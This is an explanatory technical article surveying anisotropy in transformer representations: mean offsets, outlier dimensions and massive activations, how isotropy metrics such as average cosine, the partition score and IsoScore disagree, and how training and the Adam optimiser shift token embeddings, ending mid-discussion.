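# Anisotropy, outlier dimensions and massive activations in transformer representations

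## Transformer vectors and the three ways they are distorted

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It represents each piece of text as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow from the origin of a space with that many dimensions. Any information the network has extracted from a text must be in these vectors, so people who study the inside of a model spend much of their time measuring which vectors lie close together and what different directions represent.

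Transformer vectors are anisotropic, meaning they are spread unevenly over directions. This makes the measurements harder to interpret than if the vectors were isotropic, or evenly spread. The anisotropy has at least three separate causes, which the literature often conflates. All the vectors may share a common component, a few coordinates may be far larger than the others, and a few tokens may carry values thousands of times the normal size. Telling these causes apart takes some knowledge of how the vectors arise and a little statistics.

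### From text to vectors and back

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. An embedding table then supplies a learned vector with $d$ coordinates for each token, called the token embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the rest of the computation in terms that later work has largely kept. Each token has a running vector, its residual stream. Every block of the network computes an output from that vector and adds it to the stream, so at any depth the stream equals the original embedding plus the sum of all block outputs so far. The residual-stream vector after a given layer is the token's hidden state, also called its contextual representation because it depends on the surrounding text as well as on the token.

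A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. Each of its heads computes three shorter vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. It scores every available token by the dot product of that token's key with the current token's query, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values with those weights. The feed-forward block works on each token alone: it multiplies the vector by weight matrices, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back to $d$ coordinates. For the Llama family, whose design many other open models follow, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the update as

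$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i)),$$

where $F_i$ is an attention block and a feed-forward block by turns. One consequence will come up again and again: a large number that one block adds to the stream stays there until some later block adds its negative.

After the last block, the model normalises the hidden state once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column per vocabulary entry. This gives a score $y_v$ for every possible next token $v$. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities, $p_v = e^{y_v} / \sum_w e^{y_w}$. Attention heads also use softmax to compute their weights.

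That leaves the normalisation step. Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, most recent ones RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper substitute. For a vector $a$ with $d$ coordinates,

$$\text{LayerNorm:}\;\; \bar a_i = \frac{a_i - m}{s}\, g_i \qquad\qquad \text{RMSNorm:}\;\; \bar a_i = \frac{a_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} a_j^2}}\, g_i$$

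Here $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of that one vector's coordinates, and $g_i$ is a learned multiplier called the gain. LayerNorm centres the vector and then scales it. RMSNorm skips the centring, so the two give identical results when the coordinates average zero. Before applying the gain, RMSNorm scales every vector to length $\sqrt{d}$.

LayerNorm centres each token's vector by subtracting the mean of its coordinates from every coordinate. It does not subtract the average vector across tokens, so a component shared by all tokens generally survives both kinds of normalisation.

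Both formulas divide each coordinate by a quantity that depends on the squares of all the coordinates, so changing one coordinate rescales the others. For example, if a vector has 4,096 coordinates that are all about 1 in size and one of them is raised to 1,000, the divisor goes from about 1 to about 15.7. The large coordinate becomes about 64 and the others shrink to about 0.06, so the next block receives a vector close to one with a single nonzero entry.

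### Four vectors

The statistics fit on a square. Take four tokens with two coordinates each: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1).

Their mean, taken coordinate by coordinate, is (0, 0). Their covariance matrix describes the scatter around that mean. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, here 1 and 1, and its off-diagonal entry holds the average product of the two coordinates' deviations, here 0. The principal components are perpendicular directions ranked by the variance along them. They are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the variances are the eigenvalues. The first, PC1, is the direction along which the centred vectors vary most. The square varies equally in every direction, so any direction can serve as PC1, and it accounts for 50% of the variance.

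Cosine similarity compares two vectors by angle:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert \lVert v\rVert} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert \lVert v\rVert}$$

It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, used the sum on the right to split a similarity into one contribution per coordinate. The split makes plain that a coordinate counts in proportion to its size in both vectors. In the square, the two diagonal pairs have cosine −1 and the four adjacent pairs have cosine 0, an average of −0.33. (The negative value comes from having only four vectors. For a large, evenly spread set the average approaches 0.)

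### Three distortions

Adding 5 to the first coordinate of every token changes the square to (6, 1), (6, −1), (4, 1), (4, −1) and moves its mean to (5, 0). This is a mean offset. The covariance matrix does not change, because it is computed after subtracting the mean. The average cosine, however, rises from −0.33 to 0.94, and even the tokens from opposite corners, (6, 1) and (4, −1), now have a cosine of 0.92. Vectors can therefore have cosines close to 1 even when they are spread evenly around their mean.

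Offsets of this kind predate transformers. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (Stankevičius and Lukoševičius, 2025) reviews earlier work in which researchers found a nonzero common vector in all the older word-embedding models they examined. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) splits each vector into a constant part and a varying part, $x = \mu + (x - \mu)$, and measures the severity of the offset with the ratio $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert / \lVert\sigma\rVert$, the length of the mean vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. This ratio is 0 for the original square and about 3.5 for the shifted one.

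The second distortion multiplies the first coordinate of the original square by 10, giving (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). The first coordinate is now an outlier dimension, one whose values are far larger than those of other coordinates for most tokens. The mean stays at the origin, but the variance of the first coordinate rises to 100 and PC1 takes 99% of the total. The average cosine is still −0.33, even though individual similarities have changed greatly. The tokens (10, 1) and (10, −1), once at right angles, now have a cosine of 0.98, and the second coordinate has almost no effect on which tokens count as similar.

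Outlier dimensions seem to be close to universal. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports a handful of coordinates ten to a hundred times the median in every transformer it covers. In theory, these should not exist. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that acts on it, without changing the model's behaviour, so no single coordinate should mean more than any other direction. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that this prediction is false in practice. Timkey and van Schijndel call the outliers "rogue dimensions", while Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) call them "residual sinks" in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*.

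The third distortion changes almost none of the values. Three corners of the square stay where they are, and the first token changes from (1, 1) to (1000, 1). The value 1000 is a massive activation. It moves the mean to about (250, 0), where there is no token, and puts more than 99.99% of the variance on PC1. The average cosine barely moves, from −0.33 to −0.28, because cosine divides out each vector's length and the extreme token affects only the pairs that contain it. Those make up half the pairs in a set of four but only one in five hundred in a set of a thousand.

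Real cases are about as lopsided as the toy example. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a value massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median of its hidden state. The largest in Llama 2 7B was 2,622, against a median of 0.2. Massive values occurred in two fixed coordinates, 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. A short input therefore had at most four of them among about 40,000 values.

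The table sets out the general effect of each distortion, with the figures from the square in brackets.

| | Tokens affected | Coordinates affected | Mean | Covariance | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | At the origin | Equal in all directions (PC1 50%) | Near 0 for large sets (−0.33) |
| Mean offset | All | One shared direction, which may involve any number of coordinates | Moves away from the origin (5, 0) | No change (PC1 50%) | Rises towards 1 (0.94) |
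| Outlier dimension, values of both signs | Most | A few | Stays near the origin (0, 0) | Variance piles up on those coordinates (PC1 99%) | Little change (−0.33), though single pairs change greatly |
| Massive activation | A few | A few | Moves towards the extreme tokens (250, 0) | Nearly all variance on one direction (PC1 over 99.99%) | Little change (−0.28) |

### Where the three overlap

The outlier dimension in the table has both positive and negative values. Many real ones keep the same sign for nearly every token, so they also shift the mean. In the final layer of XLNet, a language model from 2019, Timkey and van Schijndel found that coordinate 667 averaged 180, while the other coordinates averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Coordinate 667 is therefore both an outlier dimension and a mean offset along one axis. Simon and colleagues use a more extreme example, in which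 one coordinate stays at about 1,000 for every input while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Such a coordinate inflates the average cosine but adds nothing to the variance.

The reverse does not hold. An offset can be spread thinly over hundreds of coordinates, none of which looks unusual.

Massive activations sit in outlier dimensions in some models but not in others. Sun, Chen and colleagues define a massive activation as one number, at one token and one coordinate, and an outlier dimension as a whole column of numbers, one for each token. In Llama 2, they identified outlier dimensions using an earlier and fairly loose criterion (values above 6 in a quarter of the layers and for 6% of the tokens). They found 10 in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, and none of them held massive activations.

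In newer models, outlier dimensions and massive activations do not always occur together. In Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, Qiu and colleagues found massive activations above 1,000 on the first token in coordinates 1806 and 1423. Coordinate 1423 was also large for most other tokens, which makes it an outlier dimension too. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, however, has outlier dimensions but no massive activations on real tokens. In Qwen3-Next, the largest value anywhere in the residual stream was 38.5, far too small to count as massive, yet coordinate 1572 was still larger than the rest across many tokens. This suggests that the two are distinct phenomena that some models happen to place in the same coordinate.

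A lopsided covariance matrix does not show which tokens cause the imbalance. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the middle layers of ten models from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-70B and found that PC1 accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. When they left out the first token of each text, PC1's share in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 97% to 3%, so that one position had produced nearly all of the imbalance. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%, so the large values there cannot be confined to the first token.

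### Size and meaning

These distortions matter because the tools researchers commonly use are sensitive to magnitude. Cosine similarity weights each coordinate by the product of its values in the two vectors. Sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild a model's activations from a few active directions out of a large learned dictionary, train on squared error, so a direction with a hundred times the variance counts a hundred times as much toward the error. Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries on Qwen-2.5-7B that accounted for 99.96% of the total variance but only two-thirds of the variance outside PC1.

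It would be fair for large directions to dominate cosine similarity if the model relied on them to tell texts apart. Timkey and van Schijndel tested a closely related question by setting individual coordinates to zero in the last four layers of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet and measuring how much the predicted word probabilities changed. In the final layer of each model, the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity did not dominate the predictions, though the mismatch was milder in BERT.

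The gain $g_i$ of the normalisation step explains part of this. Qiu and colleagues found that models with strong outlier dimensions learn very small gains for those coordinates, for example 0.006 where the average is about 1. If one coordinate has the value 100 and the other 4,095 have size 1, RMSNorm scales them to 54 and 0.54 before the gains are applied. The gain then reduces the large coordinate to 0.32, which is smaller than the others. The next block therefore receives a smaller-than-average value from a coordinate that is a hundred times larger than the rest in the raw residual stream. The large value still affects the block's input, because its presence during normalisation roughly halves all the other coordinates.

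Large values can be essential to a model even when they carry almost no information about the text it is processing. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four massive activations of Llama 2 7B to zero at the layer where they first appear, the model stopped producing usable predictions. Performance hardly changed when they instead replaced the same four values with their averages over a hundred other texts.

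## Measuring isotropy and why the metrics disagree

Researchers have at least half a dozen measures of how evenly vectors are spread, and changing the measure can reverse the ranking of two sets of vectors. Much of the disagreement arises because "isotropic" has two meanings in this literature. Some authors call vectors isotropic when they point in all directions from the origin about equally often. A shared offset is enough to make vectors anisotropic in this sense. *IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for vectors with the same variance in every direction around their mean, wherever the mean lies, so that their covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity matrix.

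Two Gaussian clouds of points in 100 dimensions illustrate the different meanings of anisotropy. Cloud A has only a mean offset, with a variance of 1 in every coordinate and a mean at a distance of 30 from the origin. Cloud B has only an outlier dimension, with its mean at the origin, a variance of 900 in the first coordinate and a variance of 1 in the other 99. The average squared length of the points is almost equal in the two clouds, at 1,000 in A and 999 in B.

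### Average cosine and the mean-norm ratio

The most common measure is the average cosine similarity of randomly paired vectors. In cloud A, the expected dot product of two independent points is 30² = 900 and the expected squared length of a point is 900 + 100 = 1,000, so the average cosine is about 0.9. In cloud B it is 0, because every point is as likely as its reflection through the origin.

Averaging over all pairs in a set of $n$ vectors, including each vector paired with itself, gives the squared length of a single vector:

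$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\cos(x_i,x_j)=\left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{x_i}{\lVert x_i\rVert}\right\rVert^2$$

Average cosine similarity depends on the mean of the vectors after each is scaled to length 1, so it is 0 whenever the directions cancel, even if all the points lie on a straight line through the origin. Marbut, McKinney-Bock and Wheeler (2022) tested the measure on seven synthetic clouds in *Reliable Measures of Spread in High Dimensional Latent Spaces*. In 100 dimensions, a uniformly filled ball and a set of tight clusters placed symmetrically around the origin had the same average cosine, 0.0007.

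The mean-norm ratio divides the length of the average vector by the average length of the vectors:

$$\mathrm{MNR}=\frac{\left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i\right\rVert}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert x_i\rVert}$$

This ratio is 0.95 for cloud A and 0 for cloud B. When all vectors have similar lengths, its square is roughly the average cosine, so the ratio adds little to the cosine. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) reports both. In CodeLlama, one of its three models, the ratio ranges from 0.85 to 0.99 across layers and the cosine from 0.74 to 0.97. Simon and colleagues use a third version of the same quantity, γ, to predict dead features. For cloud A, γ = 30/10 = 3, and γ²/(1 + γ²) gives the average cosine of 0.9.

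### The partition score

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, built their score on a function from an earlier theory of word vectors. For a direction $c$ of length 1, the function adds up an exponential over all the vectors, and the score compares its smallest value with its largest:

$$Z(c)=\sum_x e^{c\cdot x}\qquad\qquad I=\frac{\min_c Z(c)}{\max_c Z(c)}$$

Evenly spread vectors give nearly the same $Z$ in every direction and a score near 1. Mu and Viswanath expanded the exponential as a series, in which the first term that varies with $c$ depends on the mean of the vectors and the next depends on how unequal their squared projections are. Offsets and outlier dimensions both lower the score, so a low value does not show which is present.

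There are infinitely many directions to search, so Mu and Viswanath evaluated $Z$ only at the eigenvectors of $V^\top V$, where $V$ is the matrix with one vector per row. For cloud A the exact score is $e^{-60}$ and the approximation gives $e^{-30}$, because the eigenvectors include the direction of the mean or its opposite but never both. Either score is effectively 0. Cloud B also scores effectively 0 even though it is already centred, which is a counterexample to Rudman and colleagues' claim that centring the data makes this score indicate maximal isotropy.

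The score also depends on the vectors' scale. Dividing every vector in both clouds by 31.6 brings the typical length to 1 without changing the clouds' shapes, but the approximate scores become 0.39 for A and 0.64 for B. Scale, rather than evenness, probably also explains most of the gap between the scores Mu and Viswanath report for two older sets of word vectors, 0.7 for word2vec and 0.065 for GloVe. The two sets' mean-norm ratios are close, at 0.34 and 0.38, but GloVe's vectors are four times as long. A cloud with little variance scores about $e^{-\lVert\mu\rVert}$, so the lengths of the two mean vectors alone would produce scores of 0.50 and 0.04.

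Marbut and colleagues also object that the score depends on the signs of the eigenvectors, which are arbitrary. The exponential gives positive projections far more weight than negative ones, so reversing an eigenvector can change the score a good deal. The score also ranked their clusters inconsistently. In two dimensions, clusters shifted off-centre scored 0.93 and symmetric ones 0.79, but in 100 dimensions the off-centre clusters scored 0.83 and the symmetric ones 0.98. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021) adds a companion measure, the standard deviation of $Z$ over all the eigenvectors divided by its average. This measure uses every eigenvector instead of only the two that give the extreme values of $Z$, but it keeps the exponential, so it still depends on scale and sign.

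### Measures of the covariance matrix

The remaining measures use the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$ of the covariance matrix. The simplest is PC1's share of the total variance, $\lambda_1/\sum_i\lambda_i$, which is 1% for cloud A and 900/999 = 90% for cloud B. This share does not depend on how the remaining variance is distributed.

The participation ratio takes all the eigenvalues into account:

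$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

If $k$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly $k$, so we can read it as a count of the directions in use. Cloud A has a ratio of 100 and cloud B a ratio of 999²/(900² + 99) ≈ 1.2. The effective rank, $\exp(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i)$ with $p_i=\lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$, is a similar count that gives more weight to weak directions. For cloud B it is 2.2. Marbut and colleagues recommend a measure they call eigenvalue early enrichment. They plot the running total of the eigenvalues and take the area between that curve and a straight line, as a share of the largest possible area. Cloud A scores 0 and cloud B about 0.89.

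All these measures depend only on variances, so an offset of any size does not change them. The square of four tokens in the previous section has a perfectly even covariance matrix even though it contains only four points.

### IsoScore, step by step

Rudman and colleagues designed IsoScore to measure how far a covariance matrix is from a multiple of the identity. For cloud B, where $d$ = 100, the calculation goes as follows.

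1. Rotate the data onto its principal components, which removes all correlations between coordinates.
2. List the variances: (900, 1, …, 1).
3. Rescale this list, treated as a vector, to length $\sqrt d$ = 10. The result is about (9.999, 0.011, …, 0.011).
4. Measure its distance from (1, 1, …, 1), which is 13.33, and divide by the largest distance possible, $\sqrt{2(d-\sqrt d)}$ = 13.42. The quotient is the isotropy defect, $\delta$ = 0.994.
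5. Convert the defect into a number of dimensions, $k=(d-\delta^2(d-\sqrt d))^2/d$ = 1.23.
6. Stretch the range from 1 to $d$ onto the range from 0 to 1: $\mathrm{IsoScore}=(k-1)/(d-1)$ = 0.002.

The number in step 5 is the participation ratio. Substituting the definition of $\delta$ into the expression for $k$ gives $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$. IsoScore is therefore the participation ratio rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the two always rank sets of the same dimension in the same order. The rescaling makes low values hard to read. With 4,096 coordinates, participation ratios of 4 and 40 become IsoScores of 0.0007 and 0.0095, so a tenfold difference is invisible on most plots.

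| Measure | Question it answers | Cloud A | Cloud B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | Do the vectors lean the same way from the origin? | 0.90 | 0 |
| Mean-norm ratio | How large is the shared component next to a typical vector? | 0.95 | 0 |
| Partition score (eigenvectors) | Does any direction stand out, through the mean or the variance, at this scale? | ≈ 0 (0.39 after rescaling) | ≈ 0 (0.64 after rescaling) |
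| PC1 share | How much variance lies along the strongest direction? | 1% | 90% |
| Participation ratio | How many directions carry the variance? | 100 | 1.2 |
| Effective rank | The same, with more weight on weak directions | 100 | 2.2 |
| Early enrichment | How much do the leading directions dominate? | 0 | 0.89 |
| IsoScore | What fraction of the directions carry the variance? | 1 | 0.002 |

### Six tests

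Rudman and colleagues compared IsoScore with four other measures on synthetic data: the average cosine, the partition score, the intrinsic dimension divided by $d$, and the variance explained by the first $k$ principal components divided by $k/d$. Intrinsic dimension is an estimate of the dimension of the surface on which the points lie.

| Test | IsoScore | Average cosine | Partition score | Intrinsic dimension | Variance explained |
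|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Moving the mean changes nothing | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| 2. Multiplying the covariance by a constant changes nothing | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| 3. Raising one variance lowers the score towards 0 | pass | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| 4. Rotating the data changes nothing | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| 5. The score tracks the fraction of dimensions in use | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
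| 6. A small subgroup does not dominate | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail |

The first test used 100,000 points from a 10-dimensional Gaussian with equal variances and moved the mean from 0 to 20 in every coordinate. The third raised one of ten variances from 1 to 75. The fifth used 25 coordinates and changed how many of them had any variance, from 1 to 25. In that test, the average cosine similarity stayed near 0 even when all the points lay on a single line. The sixth, called the "skewered meatball", mixed 1,000 points on a line with up to 150,000 points from a ball, and a good metric had to reach 0.5 when the two groups were the same size.

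Some of the failures depend on the test setup. For test 2, the paper's main text gives a mean of zero, but its appendix gives a mean of 3 in each coordinate. The average cosine can fail only with the mean of 3, because with a zero mean it stays at 0 whatever the variance. In test 4, the partition score of a two-dimensional cloud rose from 0.45 to 0.67 after a rotation. The score should not have changed, because the eigenvectors rotate with the cloud and the sums $Z(c)$ should stay the same. Using the rows of the eigenvector matrix as directions, instead of the correct columns, would produce 0.67, so the error may be in the code rather than the measure.

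The choice of tests is a larger concern. Rudman and colleagues derived all six from their own definition of isotropy as a property of the covariance matrix, so a score computed from that matrix is bound to do well. The average cosine fails the first test because it changes with the mean. But checking whether an offset is inflating similarities requires a measure that changes with the mean, so IsoScore would be useless for that purpose.

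They then scored GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT on text from Wikipedia. IsoScore was below 0.18 in every case and did not fall significantly with depth, although earlier work based on cosines had described deeper layers as less isotropic. Their average cosines were also lower than the published ones. They attributed this to sampling noise, because some earlier studies had drawn only 1,000 pairs, while they drew 250,000. Noise is unlikely to account for much of the difference, because cosines lie between −1 and 1 and the standard error over 1,000 independent pairs is therefore at most about 0.03. A different selection of texts or tokens seems a more likely cause.

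### Too few tokens, or one that is too large

Covariance measures need far more data. A sample of $N$ points has variance in at most $N-1$ directions, so a small sample makes any point cloud look anisotropic. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023) demonstrates this with a 768-dimensional Gaussian whose true IsoScore is 0.86. For samples not much larger than 768 points, IsoScore was too low every time.

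For Gaussian data the size of the error follows a simple approximation:

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{sample}}}\approx\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}}+\frac{1}{N}$$

With 100 points from cloud A, the participation ratio comes out near 50 instead of 100. It takes about 10,000 points to reach 99. Using only 100 points barely changes the result for cloud B, because 1/1.2 is much larger than 1/100. Small samples therefore lower the estimate most for the most even sets, which shrinks the measured difference between even and uneven sets.

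Rudman and Eickhoff's remedy, IsoScore*, replaces the covariance matrix of the sample with a blend:

$$\Sigma_\zeta=(1-\zeta)\,\Sigma_X+\zeta\,\Sigma_S$$

$\Sigma_X$ comes from the small sample, $\Sigma_S$ comes from a much larger one, and $\zeta$ sets how the two are weighted. (This follows the paper's pseudocode, but its prose attaches $\zeta$ to the other term.) The remaining steps are those of IsoScore, so IsoScore* is identical to IsoScore when $\zeta$ = 0. The blend gave stable estimates from as few as 700 points in 768 dimensions. Unlike IsoScore, IsoScore* is differentiable, which allowed the researchers to use it as a training penalty.

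A single massive activation can distort some isotropy metrics even in a large sample. If one of 10,000 points from cloud A is given a value of 3,000 in a coordinate at right angles to the mean, it adds 3,000²/10,000 = 900 to that coordinate's variance, and the covariance matrix becomes that of cloud B. The largest activation in Llama 2 7B is about this size. PC1's share rises from 1% to 90%, the participation ratio drops from 100 to 1.2, and IsoScore drops from 1 to 0.002, though the other 9,999 points are unchanged. The average cosine changes by less than 0.001.

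The partition score behaves worst. If the relevant eigenvector points towards the extreme token, $Z$ contains the term $e^{3000}$, which overflows ordinary floating-point arithmetic. If it points away, the term is $e^{-3000}$ and the token has no effect.

The skewered meatball example does not cover this case, because it mixes large groups of points with moderate values. Delisle and Tan's figures for Llama-3.1-8B show that real models do produce it. We can therefore infer little about ordinary tokens from a transformer's low covariance score until the measurement is repeated without the extreme tokens.

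### Which measures papers used in 2026

Trott and Rivière (2026) state in *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* that no metric for isotropy is generally agreed on, and other papers from the same year support this.

Diera and colleagues wanted to know whether they could trust raw cosines between programs in different languages. The average cosine and the mean-norm ratio suit that question because both detect the shared component that inflates these cosines. After finding average cosines of at least 0.74 in every layer, they centred the vectors before comparing languages. Neither measure can show whether an outlier dimension dominates the cosines that remain after centring.

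Trott and Rivière compared the isotropy of multilingual and monolingual models. Their main measure centres the token vectors of a sentence, scales them to length 1 and averages the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) over all pairs. After centring, this average depends almost entirely on the number of tokens. Centred vectors sum to zero, so if $n$ of them have equal lengths, the average cosine of distinct pairs must be $-1/(n-1)$ whatever their arrangement. Going from 8 tokens to 9 lowers the average distance by 0.018, and multilingual models scored 0.02 lower than monolingual ones. Multilingual models also split words into more tokens, and Trott and Rivière mention that tokenisation might produce the difference in isotropy. However, two uncentred measures in their appendix also showed lower isotropy in multilingual models, and the formula does not apply to those.

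The partition score is also still in use. In *SemPA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied it to sentence vectors from two Llama models, along with uniformity, which is the logarithm of the average of $e^{-2\lVert x-y\rVert^2}$ over pairs of unit-length vectors. Uniformity measures how well individual vectors are spread apart, and lower values are better. The two measures disagreed on LLaMA2-7B. Replacing a plain average over tokens with a prompt that asks for the sentence's meaning in one word improved uniformity from −0.76 to −1.01 but worsened the partition score from 0.43 to 0.42. If Chen and colleagues also scaled their vectors to unit length for the partition score, 0.42 is close to total collapse, because unit-length vectors that all point the same way score $e^{-1}$ ≈ 0.37.

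In *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, Meyer and Buys (2026) measured both average cosine and IsoScore for nine models and 30 languages. They describe average cosine as a local measure of how separable individual vectors are, which is misleading because the average depends only on one mean vector and can be 0 for a set full of near-duplicates. They are right that the two metrics measure different things. In the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, languages with more training data had lower cosines (a rank correlation of −0.95) and higher IsoScores (0.85). Halfway through the same model, the correlation with cosine was still −0.93, but the correlation with IsoScore was only 0.06. Further training with a penalty on cosine similarity lowered the final-layer average cosine of Qwen3 8B by 0.69 and left its IsoScore unchanged to three decimal places.

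## How training shifts token embeddings away from the origin

In a trained model, token embeddings have a mean offset even before the model processes any text, so they are the simplest place to study where offsets come from. Each token also has an output embedding, which is its column in the unembedding matrix. The dot product of this embedding with the final hidden state $h$ is the token's score, or logit. Many models use the same matrix for input and output embeddings, a practice called weight tying.

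### Rare tokens and the narrow cone

In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) trained a transformer with tied embeddings to translate English into German. Nearly all pairs of token embeddings had a positive cosine, and a two-dimensional projection showed the embeddings in a narrow cone. Vectors from the older word2vec method and the output weights of a small image classifier were spread around the origin. Gao and colleagues called the difference representation degeneration and attributed it to rare tokens.

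Their argument starts with a token that never occurs in the training text. Training can only make this token less likely, so it chooses the token's embedding $w$ to minimise

$$\sum_i \log\left(e^{h_i\cdot w}+C_i\right)$$

where $h_i$ is the hidden state at position $i$ and $C_i$ is the contribution of all the other tokens. Suppose that some direction has a negative dot product with every hidden state. Moving $w$ further in that direction always lowers the loss, so $w$ heads for infinity. Such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states, the smallest convex region that contains them all, leaves out the origin. Every unseen token has the same objective, so they should all move into the same region.

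LayerNorm almost guarantees that all hidden states lean to one side of the origin. In these models, it multiplies the centred vector by a gain $g$ and then adds a learned bias $b$. The centred coordinates sum to zero, so every hidden state satisfies $\sum_j h_j/g_j=\sum_j b_j/g_j$. This equation defines a hyperplane, which misses the origin unless the right-hand side is exactly zero. Most recent models lack this guarantee because they use RMSNorm, which neither centres the vector nor adds a bias. Their hidden states may still all lean to one side of the origin, but this has to be measured.

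Real tokens do occur, if rarely. For a token that appears in a small share $\varepsilon$ of sentences, Gao and colleagues bounded how far those sentences can move the best embedding from where the other sentences alone would put it. The squared distance is at most

$$\frac{4\varepsilon B}{\alpha-\varepsilon(\alpha+\beta)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the minimum curvature of the loss on sentences without the token, $B$ limits the size of the loss on sentences with it, and $\beta$ limits how sharply the loss on sentences with it can curve downwards. Two rare tokens are absent from almost the same sentences, so their best embeddings should be close together. However, the bound requires $\alpha$ to be positive, which is not the case if the loss keeps falling as the embedding grows to infinity. Something else, such as a penalty on long embeddings, then has to make the curvature positive.

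As a remedy, Gao and colleagues added the average cosine between different tokens' embeddings to the training loss. English–German translation improved from 27.3 to 28.4 BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. On the WikiText-2 language-modelling benchmark, the perplexity of their best recurrent network fell from 52.0 to 50.0. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.)

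Two other penalties followed in 2020. *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues) proved that the embeddings can still degenerate under the cosine penalty and proposed Laplacian regularisation instead. *Improving Neural Language Generation with Spectrum Control* (Huang, Huang and colleagues) steered the singular values of the output embedding matrix towards a slowly decaying distribution. Singular values measure how far the embeddings extend from the origin along a set of perpendicular directions, so a large shared offset produces one very large value.

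### A round cloud in the wrong place

A ball of points that has moved away from the origin looks like a cone from there. In cloud A of the previous section, nearly every point lies about 18° from the direction of the mean, even though the cloud is perfectly round. *Too Much in Common* (Biś, Podkorytov and Liu, 2021) found that token embeddings are also nearly isotropic around their own mean, and that most of their anisotropy comes from a shift they all share.

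The average cosine depends only on the mean of the embeddings after each is scaled to unit length, so the cosine penalty mostly shifts the embeddings as a group back towards the origin.

Biś and colleagues attributed the shift to a "common enemy effect". At each position in the training text, gradient descent pushes the correct token's embedding towards the hidden state $h$ and all the others away from it. With a vocabulary of 50,000, one embedding is pushed towards $h$ and 49,999 are pushed away. Counting these pushes without considering their size suggests that the whole cloud should drift away from the hidden states.

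### Why the pushes cancel, and how Adam unbalances them

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, took the sizes into account. Let $e_i$ be the output embedding of token $i$, $p_i$ the probability that the model assigns to it, and $t$ the correct token. The loss is $-\log p_t$. Its derivative with respect to the logit $e_i\cdot h$ is $p_i-\delta_{it}$, where $\delta_{it}$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. The derivative of that logit with respect to $e_i$ is $h$, so the gradient for token $i$ is

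$$g_i=-(\delta_{it}-p_i)\,h$$

The correct token moves towards $h$ in proportion to $1-p_t$, and each other token moves away in proportion to its own probability. Those other probabilities add up to $1-p_t$, so the many small pushes exactly balance the one large push:

$$\sum_i g_i=-\left(1-\sum_i p_i\right)h=0$$

Plain gradient descent multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate, so the mean embedding stays where it started. Momentum does not change this, because it only adds up past gradients.

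Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, does change the mean embedding. For each parameter, it keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient, called the second moment, and takes a step proportional to $m/\sqrt{v}$. The $m_i$ of the different tokens still sum to zero, but the steps generally do not, because Adam divides each $m_i$ by a different $\sqrt{v_i}$.

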